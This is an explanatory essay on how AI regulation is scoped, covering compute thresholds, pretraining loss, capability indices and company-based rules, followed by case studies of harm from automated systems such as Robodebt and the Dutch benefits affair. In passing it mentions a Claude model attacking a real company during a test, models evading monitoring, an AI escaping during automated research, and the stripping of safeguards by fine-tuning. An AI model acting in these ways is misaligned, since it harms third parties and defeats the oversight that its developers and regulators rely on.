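Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and can argue that the model doesn't pose such a risk. Unless that argument succeeds, the developer must test the model (including by attacking its safeguards), reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

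The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. It considers the model's size, training data, test results, autonomy, access to tools and number of users, and it presumes a large market impact once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This lets it regulate a dangerous model trained with less compute, although officials have to notice the model first. The Commission probably couldn't do this for a specialised model like Evo 2.

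California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish a report on the model when they release it, tell the state about critical safety incidents and refrain from punishing whistleblowers. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state confidential summaries of any catastrophic risk from using their models inside the company, according to the digest in LegiScan's *Bill Text*. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for each violation.

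According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators narrowed the law before passing it to address opponents' concerns. They raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, excluded models below the compute threshold and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025, and legislators then amended it to resemble SB 53, with the same compute and revenue tests. From January 2027, large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. The paper argues that compulsory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

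President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to tell the federal government about training runs above 10^26 operations, along with their security measures and the results of their safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Other ways in or further tests | Main duties | Status |
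|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The Commission can designate models below it | Notify, test, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | In force |
| SB 53 | 10^26 | More duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish reports and frameworks, report incidents | In force |
| RAISE Act | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million | Publish frameworks, report incidents | From January 2027 |
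| 2023 US order | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | None | Report training, security and test results | Revoked |

None of these rules bans a model for exceeding the threshold. They mostly require developers to disclose information and look for danger.

The biological threshold shows that a compute rule can work better when it targets a particular danger. Evo 2 took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is far below the general thresholds but 22 times the biological one. However, a model trained with the same amount of compute on only crop genomes would also exceed the biological threshold, because the threshold doesn't measure which organisms are in the data. Compute thresholds also wouldn't help with voice cloning, which takes far too little compute to reach them.

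### The case for compute as a first filter, and the case against

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that training compute is the best available way to decide which general-purpose models deserve a closer look. They emphasise that it correlates with capability, is available early in a model's life and can be verified by outsiders. They conclude that it works better as an initial filter than other measures, such as parameter counts, amounts of data and estimates of risk, and that regulators should update the threshold as the technology changes.

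The computer scientist Sara Hooker objected the same year that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing", in a passage quoted by *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). She called fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". If developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less compute, a threshold that separates dangerous models from safe ones today will do so much less reliably in a few years.

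Heim and Koessler also expected the relationship between training compute and danger to change, so the disagreement is smaller than it might seem. The main question is whether legislatures can update a compute threshold quickly enough for it to remain a useful filter. In California, the technology department is supposed to recommend changes to SB 53's definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature has to adopt them. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold faster because it doesn't need a new act of parliament.

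A first filter must catch nearly all dangerous models. In 2024, a training compute threshold of 10^26 operations seemed likely to do that for the near future, because hardly any model had reached it and the next generation was expected to. By late 2026, however, some of the most capable models were below it.

### What Anthropic disclosed

Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan adds that outsiders' estimates have typically been too high and that better algorithms, more than bigger training runs, have driven the recent growth in capability. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote on X that many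 of the models were far below 10^26. The count includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

This is awkward for SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and for the Hawley–Blumenthal bill in Congress, which uses the same threshold. If Anthropic has trained even one model with more than 10^26 operations, it counts as a frontier developer in California and must publish a safety framework. It must also publish a report on each new model above the threshold, but not on models below it, however capable they are. The EU's threshold is lower, so a model trained with half of 10^26 operations is still at five times the EU's threshold.

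The disclosure doesn't show that the most powerful models were trained with so little compute. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that a statement about "most" of the models is consistent with higher figures for Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest, and probably for Claude Opus 5.5. Nesov guesses that the models below the threshold include Opus 4.5 to 4.8. If so, California's threshold would not have covered Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company during a test.

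The news also matters for proposed treaties that would limit AI by monitoring large groups of chips. backslashN worries that a secret project could now reach the frontier with fewer chips than inspectors would look for. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP. Both numbers are guesses, but the reply is reasonable, because being able to train ordinary frontier models with less compute doesn't mean everyone can train the very best ones.

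### How fast a threshold goes out of date

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. The compute it needs would drop below the EU's threshold after roughly 15 months.

| Efficiency gain per year | Needed now | After one year | After two years |
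|---|---|---|---|
| Sixfold | 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Threefold | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |

The calculation assumes that the gains continue at the same rate, that they apply equally to large and small training runs, and that every developer can use them. The last assumption is doubtful, since companies keep many of their best methods secret, and a small laboratory may be a year or more behind. The sixfold figure also describes general performance on benchmarks, and nobody knows whether the compute needed for a specific dangerous skill, such as writing exploits, falls as fast. Ho and colleagues found that their estimates were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. With a threefold gain, the capability in the table would still require slightly more compute than the EU's threshold after two years.

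The true rate could also be higher. If outsiders have overestimated how much compute recent models used, as Kaplan says they have for Claude, calculations based on those estimates make the models look less efficient than they are.

More models exceed a fixed compute threshold every year because chips get cheaper and developers spend more, while models below the threshold gain dangerous abilities. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that about 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 would exceed 10^26. Those forecasts may be too high given Kaplan's disclosure. The growth is still a problem for regulators, who would have to supervise more and more models that are ordinary for their time.

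Changing the threshold fixes only one of these faults at a time. Lowering it sixfold each year would keep covering models with a given capability, but it would soon cover university projects too. Setting it at a tenth of the largest training run so far would keep the number of covered models manageable and release older models from supervision, but some of those would have abilities that were still dangerous though no longer impressive. The threshold should fall if the harm comes from an ability that is dangerous at a fixed level, such as helping to make a weapon, and rise with the largest training runs if the concern is abilities nobody has seen before.

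### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

The old relationship between compute and capability came mostly from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Developers now put much more effort into the reinforcement learning that follows. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* credits this stage with dramatic improvements in reasoning and in pursuing goals over many steps, as software engineering requires. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capability index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the previous two years. The acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reinforcement learning, though that doesn't prove it was the cause.

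SB 53 counts reinforcement learning and later modifications towards its threshold, so developers can't stay under the threshold just by moving compute from one stage to another. But the total doesn't show how a developer used the compute. Two models trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could have very different abilities if one was trained only on text and the other used a fifth of its compute to practise breaking into networks.

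Because later training counts, a model can also exceed the threshold after people have started using it. Suppose a developer releases a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations and later adds 3 × 10^25 more through reinforcement learning. The total is then 1.1 × 10^26, so SB 53 applies to the updated version. This makes sense if the update makes the model more dangerous, but the state would first hear about the model long after its release.

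Training thresholds don't count the compute a model uses when it answers. A model can write thousands of words of reasoning before replying, or try a problem a hundred times and keep the best attempt. The model with 100 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^11 operations per token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10^14. Writing 10 million tokens while looking for a flaw in a program takes 2 × 10^18, which is 10,000 times as much as the short answer but less than a millionth of the 9 × 10^24 used for training.

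*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that extra computation during inference, when a model is being used, could make a model below a training-compute threshold as powerful as those above it. But a model as capable as GPT-4 probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times its usual inference compute, because its performance would level off until researchers found ways to make longer reasoning productive. Still, the paper includes an example in which performance kept improving over a 10,000-fold increase.

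A law could in principle count this compute too, but then the same model might be above the threshold for a wealthy customer and below it for everyone else. The developer also can't know the total in advance. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests a second, lower threshold for some systems as a possible fix, although this would also cover more harmless models. Limiting how much compute a suspicious customer can buy might work better for a model on a company's own servers, but it wouldn't help once people can download the model.

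### Copying a large model into a small one

Developers can also train a small model on a large one's answers, a technique called distillation. Suppose a large model that uses 500 billion parameters per token writes 2 trillion tokens of worked solutions. That takes 2 × (500 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 2 × 10^24 operations. Training a 20-billion-parameter model on those solutions takes another 2.4 × 10^23. Even if a regulator counts both, the total is about 2.2 × 10^24, less than a quarter of the EU's threshold. But the small model may have learned much of what the large one learned from a training run fifty times bigger.

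A small model trained on a larger model's answers is usually less capable than the larger one, particularly on tasks unlike those in the answers. But someone who wants help with only one kind of attack may not mind that. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists this technique, called distillation, among the main ways that developers can stay below a compute threshold. It also says that fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in pretraining. A person could therefore download a model and fine-tune it to remove its safeguards while adding little to its total training compute.

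The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered a copy distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the copy cost more than $5 million. At $2 per chip-hour, with the same chips as before, the training and the answers in the example would cost about $3 million, so that rule would not have covered the copy either.

### Pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes a measure of what a training run achieves rather than how much compute it uses. Pretraining loss is the average penalty a model receives when predicting the next token in text it hasn't seen. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of −ln(0.5), or about 0.69, and a probability of 90% gives about 0.11. Perplexity is the same measure on a different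 scale. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Efficiency gains don't make loss obsolete as a measure, because a model that reaches a given loss with a fifth of the usual compute gets the same score as one that used the full amount. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, that none of them will cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He expects transformative new abilities when OpenAI's loss is about 0.68 to 0.70, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026).

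There may be little time to set such limits. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed 13 OpenAI models that the company tested on its own unpublished code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall from 0.70 to 0.68 would take eleven months at the old rate and about seven weeks at the new one. These figures contradict the Oxford essay's claim that the era of progress in pretraining had ended.

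oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises Kaplan's three objections to a limit on loss. Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. Developers can shift the number by changing how they organise training or format the test. A limit would also push them towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. The figures that oaoage relays from Kaplan support the first objection.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
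|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher on the index. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Comparing companies is harder still, because each measures loss on its own code and divides text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total penalty of 1,000. If one company's software splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other's into 1,300, the average penalties per token are 1.0 and 0.77. Davidmanheim warns that this would make Anthropic's models look closer to a limit than OpenAI's, because Anthropic uses more tokens per word.

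Dividing by the number of characters would remove that problem, and an independent body could keep a secret text for testing. It is harder to account for reinforcement learning, which the loss does not reflect. Loss could therefore serve as an early warning after pretraining, when a regulator still has time to ask for more tests, but not as the only limit. It may still be a better early warning than compute. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who prefers loss to compute because so much recent progress has come from using compute more efficiently.

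### Capability indices

A capability index does reflect reinforcement learning because it scores the finished model. Ho and colleagues describe how to build one from benchmarks taken by different sets of models. If model X took tests 1 and 2, and model Y took tests 2 and 3, their results on test 2 help relate their scores on the other two. With enough overlap, a statistical model can estimate each AI model's capability and each test's difficulty on one scale. Researchers can then replace a test that every model passes with a harder one and still compare new models with older ones.

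The scores are uncertain, which matters if a law uses them to determine who must comply. Epoch AI's index gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If the legal threshold were 155, the developer and the regulator could each cite this result to support their position. Both would also have reason to dispute which benchmarks belong in the index.

An index is also an average, so it has the same weakness as a test of broad human-level ability. System B, the hypothetical virus specialist, would score poorly. Nobody has shown which score corresponds to an unacceptable risk of a cyberattack or a weapon. Regulators could reasonably use the index instead of compute to decide which general-purpose models need the expensive tests, but it can't replace those tests.

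Kaplan proposes using several measures together, including overall capability, how well a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research, according to oaoage. A developer would find it harder to manipulate all of them than one. Regulators would have to decide what to do when the measures conflict, as loss and the capability index do for GPT-4.5 and o3.

### Rules for companies rather than models

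A law could instead apply to companies that do a lot of advanced AI work, regardless of how much compute any one of their models takes. SB 53 already does this in part through its revenue test. A proposed California ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, has a longer list of markers, including a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI development, more than $500 million a year in AI research spending or revenue, and more than 500 staff working on AI. Training with more than 10^26 operations is only one of the markers. The initiative also requires a company to have systems with frontier capabilities.

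A company can't escape such a rule by training a more efficient model, adding reinforcement learning or distilling one model into another. The rule also covers models the company never releases. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's loss chart included three of those, from August, September and November 2026, and the last was considerably more capable than Fable 5.2. Regulators could also ask the company about its whole research programme, including experiments that don't count towards any model's total. This matters because compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, according to Kaplan, even though individual models need less of it than outsiders thought.

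Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking three things: how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Each is better evidence about loss of control than a count of training operations. Only the company has the information needed to measure them, so Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators verify the measurements.

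Revenue is an easy marker to check, but a start-up with $3 billion in funding and no product would avoid SB 53's heavier duties even if it trained models as large as anyone's. A rule based on research spending or capital raised would cover that start-up. But a rule based on spending alone would also wrongly cover a big retailer that spends $500 million a year on AI that recommends shoes. The ballot initiative's capability requirement would probably exclude the retailer, but capability is hard to measure.

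Rules based on company size also work poorly for some dangers. Arc Institute, the nonprofit that developed Evo 2, has no large AI business. A fraudster with a voice-cloning tool, or a small group that strips the safeguards from a downloaded model, is even less likely to reach a revenue threshold. These rules work best for harms that take a large organisation's resources to create, such as an AI system that escapes during months of automated research.

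California still has to decide which companies its AI rules should cover, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) reports that an expert group convened by Governor Newsom recommended baseline standards for all AI companies in November 2026, with independent testing throughout training and deployment. The group also wants the state to be able to limit recursive self-improvement and to shut down a dangerous system in an emergency. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the shutdown power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system itself. The recommendations are a blueprint for legislation and have no legal force yet. If "all AI companies" comes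 to mean every business that sells a chatbot, the state will need a simple way to decide which to test first, and a count of training operations will probably still be part of it.

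## Harm and harmlessness in deployed systems, and rules based on use

Some of the best-documented harm from automated systems came from software that took almost no computing power to build and never held a conversation. Government offices used such software to check benefit claims, and a broker used similar software to send orders to stock exchanges. The robot Sophia, which has a face, tells jokes and became a citizen of Saudi Arabia, hurt nobody. These cases are the main argument for basing rules on how people use a system.

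### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch state pays part of the childcare costs of about 583,000 households. From 2013 the tax administration, which makes the payments, used a model to choose which claims its staff should check. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, by the national data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), describes how the model worked. It was trained on examples of correct and incorrect claims. It compared each new claim with these examples on a few dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare, and gave the claim a risk score between 0 and 1. Each month, staff checked the 100 highest-scoring claims by hand, but they couldn't see why a claim had scored highly.

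One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Not being one raised the score, but never enough on its own to put a claim near the top. The tax administration dropped the indicator in October 2018, when retraining showed that it no longer helped predict errors. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, judged the indicator's use discriminatory and later fined the finance minister a total of €2.75 million for unlawful data processing (*Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021).

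A high score could delay a payment and lead to a request for documents, but families were ruined by how officials treated any mistake they then found. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a House of Representatives inquiry, calls this the "all or nothing" approach. If a signature was missing, or parents hadn't paid their full share of the costs, officials reclaimed the allowance for the entire year. A family that received €12,000 and paid €800 of a required €1,000 would have had to repay all €12,000, while a proportionate rule might have cost them a few hundred euros. If officials also suspected malice or gross negligence, they refused a personal repayment plan, so the family would have had to repay €500 a month for two years.

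Neither the software nor the law required officials to cancel an allowance entirely. In 2009 the state's lawyer advised that they could reduce it instead and should judge each case on its merits, but also called the strict option "arguable". The tax administration chose the strict option, and the highest administrative court accepted it until October 2019. Managers also had a financial motive, because they received €25 million for extra checks and had to recoup that sum every year by reducing incorrect awards.

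People also chose many of the victims directly. When investigators suspected a childcare organisation of fraud, officials could stop the allowances of all the parents who used it before looking into any of them individually. They assumed that about 80% of such parents were in the wrong, but the inquiry found no evidence for that figure.

According to Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, the odds that the risk model would select someone in 2014 were 8.4 times as high for people of foreign descent as for others. The odds that the fraud team would investigate someone were 16.1 times as high for people of foreign descent. These ratios suggest that the human-led approach was even more lopsided than the model, though they don't explain the gaps.

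The model can account for only part of the damage. At 100 claims a month, it would have sent staff 7,200 claims from 2013 to 2018. Even if each had come from a different wronged parent, that would be about 16% of the 43,753 victims the government had recognised by the end of 2025, according to Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). The estimate is rough because the tax administration also said that in principle it checked every claim scoring above 0.8, which may have meant more than 100 in some months.

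By the end of 2025 the government had spent about €6.9 billion on redress. Victims whose cases had been fully assessed received about €40,400 on average. The compensation office missed 14,083 of the 17,937 deadlines that judges set for it. By October 2026 the budget was approaching €12 billion, and the minister in charge hoped to finish by the end of 2027, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*.

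The losses went beyond money. Courts removed 3,104 children from affected families, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024), although it is unclear from that figure how many would have been removed anyway. In November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent, and three members of parliament raised the ruling with the government (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

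A second inquiry, the House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), blamed the cabinet, parliament, the agencies and the courts. It found that flawed laws no longer distinguished fraud from honest mistakes. Most of the harm therefore came from the institutions, but the model contributed by directing suspicion at foreigners and giving staff no reasons they could question.

### Robodebt

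Australia's Robodebt scheme did comparable damage with simple arithmetic. The government used it to recover welfare overpayments going back to 2010–11, relying heavily on a method called income averaging, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). The software took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, but the person's benefit depended on what they earned in each fortnight. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, written by an expert who prepared a report for the official inquiry, explains that averaging assumed stable earnings all year. That is unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, and especially for students, whose academic year doesn't coincide with the tax year.

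Suppose a student earns nothing for 13 fortnights and correctly claims a benefit. The student then works for the other 13 fortnights of the year at A$1,000 each and claims nothing. The yearly income of A$13,000 averages A$500 a fortnight. The student owes nothing, but if the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight, the software calculates an overpayment of (500 − 150) × 0.5 = A$175 for each fortnight on the benefit, or A$2,275 in total.

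The government raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, according to *Accountability and justice*, a report that called for a royal commission. The government pursued about 381,000 of these people for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. A later government put the number of victims at more than 500,000 in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

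Officials had plenty of warning from a tribunal that repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging, yet the scheme continued until 2019, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices gave evidence to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. In 2020, after a court had found the scheme unlawful, the government settled a class action and reduced every debt based on averaging to zero, according to a summary of the commission's report. The commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023).

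A clerk with a calculator could have made the same mistakes. Automation greatly increased the scale of the harm by letting the government repeat them hundreds of thousands of times without anyone looking at a payslip. But officials chose the formula, left people to prove they owed nothing, and carried on after the tribunal's decisions. The software divided by 26 correctly, so a test of its capabilities would have found nothing wrong.

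### Failures at machine speed

Software can also do great damage before an institution has time to make a bad decision. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of faulty trading. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) sets out the cause.

Knight used a program to split large customer orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. Before an update, a technician forgot to copy the new code to one of eight servers. The update reused a setting that had once switched on a function Knight abandoned in 2003 but never deleted. On the server without the new code, the setting switched that function back on. The function was supposed to stop when it had filled an order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades and hadn't tested the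 function again, so it kept sending orders. The program made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

The failure involved no learning or intelligence. Knight did not require a second person to check updates, and it had no control that compared the orders leaving the program with those entering it. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but nobody acted on them, as the SEC stressed when it announced the case. Staff then made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. They were careless, but unlike the Dutch and Australian officials, they stopped the program as soon as they worked out how. An ordinary mistake became a disaster because the program was fast and connected directly to the market.

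A more recent failure involved machine learning, though only indirectly. Cloudflare, which carries and protects the traffic of a large share of the world's websites, uses a model to tell human visitors from bots. According to the company, on 18 November 2025 a change to database permissions doubled the size of a file that lists the features the model uses. The software that read the file had a fixed size limit, so it crashed on machines around the world. For about three hours, visitors to many sites, including X and ChatGPT, saw error pages, and Cloudflare at first suspected an attack.

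The model was dangerous because so many websites depended on the software around it, even though the model itself hadn't made a bad prediction. Most of the people who saw the error pages had probably never heard of the model, and evaluating it alone would not have shown how many websites depended on that software.

### Humanlike systems that did little harm

ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, showed how easily people respond to a humanlike manner. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT, recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Some psychiatrists suggested that programs like it could treat patients. These reactions disturbed Weizenbaum, and he became a prominent critic of AI.

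People confided in ELIZA, but it did little known harm, because it could only print sentences and few people had access to a computer that ran it. Its manner could still have led to harm in wider use. If a company had put even that simple script on 20 million phones and marketed it as therapy, some users might well have relied on it instead of getting help.

Sophia, a robot from the company Hanson Robotics, looks much more human. At a demonstration in 2016, its creator asked whether it wanted to destroy humans, and it replied that it would. The following year, Saudi Arabia announced that it had granted the robot citizenship. Sophia could make faces, hold simple conversations and recite scripted lines, but it could not act on a threat. Its main harm was probably that it made the public think machines were closer to having minds than they were. Critics also objected that the robot appeared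 to have more rights than Saudi women, who still needed a male guardian's permission for many things. This was a fair criticism of the government, but it did not show that the robot was dangerous.

Scripted customer-service agents have names and apologise politely, but a typical one can only choose from prepared answers. Mistakes still cost people money. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about C$800. The mistake harmed one passenger, and his loss was far smaller than a Dutch family's debts. He could also find out what had gone wrong and bring a claim against an identifiable company.

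Game characters show the effect of narrow scope even more clearly. A scripted shopkeeper can flatter or threaten players, but it can act only within the game. Newer characters that use language models are less predictable. In May 2025, players got an AI version of Darth Vader in *Fortnite* to swear, and the developer fixed it the same day. Such characters may upset children or encourage attachment if they can talk about anything, which is why California's companion law exempts them only if they keep to topics related to the game.

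These systems posed little danger because they couldn't act on the world, did only a few things, or were used where little was at stake if they failed. A developer can remove any of these limits without changing how humanlike the system seems, for example by letting an airline's chatbot issue refunds.

### What a lack of reports proves

A humanlike system may seem harmless only because nobody has looked for the harm. Even if researchers followed 300 users and found no serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/300, or 1%, at 95% confidence, by a common statistical rule. Among 10 million users, a 1% rate would mean 100,000 people seriously harmed. The evidence on ELIZA is weaker than such a study would provide, because it had few recorded users and nobody followed them up.

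Even large harms can go unrecognised for years. Dutch ministers treated the first well-known group of wronged parents as an isolated case until 2019, although families had been complaining since at least 2013. The best reason to think a scripted shopkeeper is safe is that it has no plausible way to do serious damage, and a lack of complaints adds only a little evidence. The same reasoning is much less reassuring for a companion chatbot, which can plausibly make someone dependent without anyone reporting it.

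Incident databases don't solve this problem. The AI Incident Database, the best known of them, relies largely on news stories and reports that people submit. Journalists are more likely to cover a strange conversation with a chatbot than a wrongly calculated debt. People who lose a benefit may not know that software was involved, and a reporter may not call that software AI.

Suppose 1,000 harmful incidents occur in a year, 200 involving chatbots and 800 involving decision software. If an incident database records 30% of the chatbot incidents and 2% of the others, it will contain 60 chatbot incidents and 16 involving decision software. Chatbots will then account for 79% of the recorded incidents, although they were involved in only 20% of all incidents. Such databases are useful for learning how systems fail, but their totals can't show which kind of system is more dangerous.

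Official inquiries have the opposite bias. Governments investigated the Dutch affair and Robodebt because they had gone badly, and plenty of software that checks benefit claims has probably never ruined anyone. The two cases prove that a system can do enormous harm without resembling a person, but not how often that happens.

### The EU's high-risk list

The EU's AI Act bases many of its duties on how a system is used. Its list of high-risk uses covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, policing, migration, justice and elections. Developers of listed systems must manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep records and make human oversight possible. Public bodies must generally assess the effects on people's rights before using such systems.

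These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to postpone them, which legislators agreed in 2026. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. For systems that public authorities already use, the deadline is August 2030.

The Dutch risk model would very probably be on the list. It learned from data, and the list includes systems that authorities use to assess whether people are eligible for benefits or to reclaim those benefits. The Act exempts some systems that only prepare a decision, but never those that profile individuals, as this one did. The exemption would therefore not apply even if, as the tax administration might argue, the model only picked claims for checking and officials made the decisions.

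The Act's duties would have helped with some of what went wrong. Proper records and data checks might have exposed the citizenship indicator years earlier, and staff who couldn't see why the model picked a claim would have struggled to meet the oversight duty. But none of the duties would have stopped officials from demanding back a year's allowance over a missing signature, or protected parents whom investigators targeted as a group without using the model.

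The Act would probably not cover Robodebt, even though recovering benefits is one of the uses that the list is meant to cover. The Act applies only to AI, which it defines as a system that infers how to produce its outputs, and its preamble excludes systems that follow rules defined solely by people. Robodebt's method was too simple to qualify, because dividing a year's income by 26 is such a rule.

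### Colorado and automated decision systems

Colorado passed a broad law on high-risk AI in 2024. It used a definition of AI based on the OECD's and a list of "consequential decisions", such as those on jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care. The legislature postponed the law to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The new law refers to automated decision-making technology instead of AI. It covers technology that processes personal data and produces outputs, such as scores or recommendations, that materially influence a consequential decision. It drops the old law's general duty to prevent discrimination by algorithms. Instead, organisations must tell people that they use the technology. After an unfavourable decision, people can get an explanation, correct wrong data and ask for a human review.

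If this law had applied to the Australian government, it would probably have covered Robodebt, since it doesn't require a system to learn or infer anything. A lawyer could object that recovering an old debt isn't a decision about access to a service. If that objection failed, the right to correct data would have dealt directly with the averaging error. But Australians could already challenge their debts at a tribunal, and although many won, the government kept using the formula on everyone else.

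Defining a system by the decision it affects is an older idea than Colorado's law. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, a US congressional bill that never passed. The bill defined an "automated decision system" as a computational process that makes a decision, or facilitates human decision-making, that affects consumers. This definition depends on the decision's impact and covers statistics and other data processing as well as machine learning. The paper notes that legislators had to revise definitions based on capability after ChatGPT appeared, but didn't have to revise this one.

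The 2019 definition would cover the Dutch model because it includes technology that "facilitates" decisions, and the model selected claims for people to check but decided none of them. California's current privacy rules may not cover it, because they apply only to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions. European data protection law likewise has special restrictions on decisions based solely on automated processing. In April 2024, years after the scandal broke, the Dutch government was still asking its regulator about automated tools that select tax returns and benefit claims. That request led to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024).

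The table assumes that each rule had applied to the country and organisation involved.

| System | EU high-risk list | Colorado's 2026 law | 2019 definition of an automated decision system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch risk model | Very probably covered | Debatable, because staff made the decisions | Covered |
| Robodebt | Probably not, because it followed fixed rules | Probably covered | Covered |
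| Knight Capital's trading program | Not covered | Not covered | Debatable |
| Cloudflare's bot detector | Probably not, because cybersecurity tools are excluded | Not covered | Debatable |

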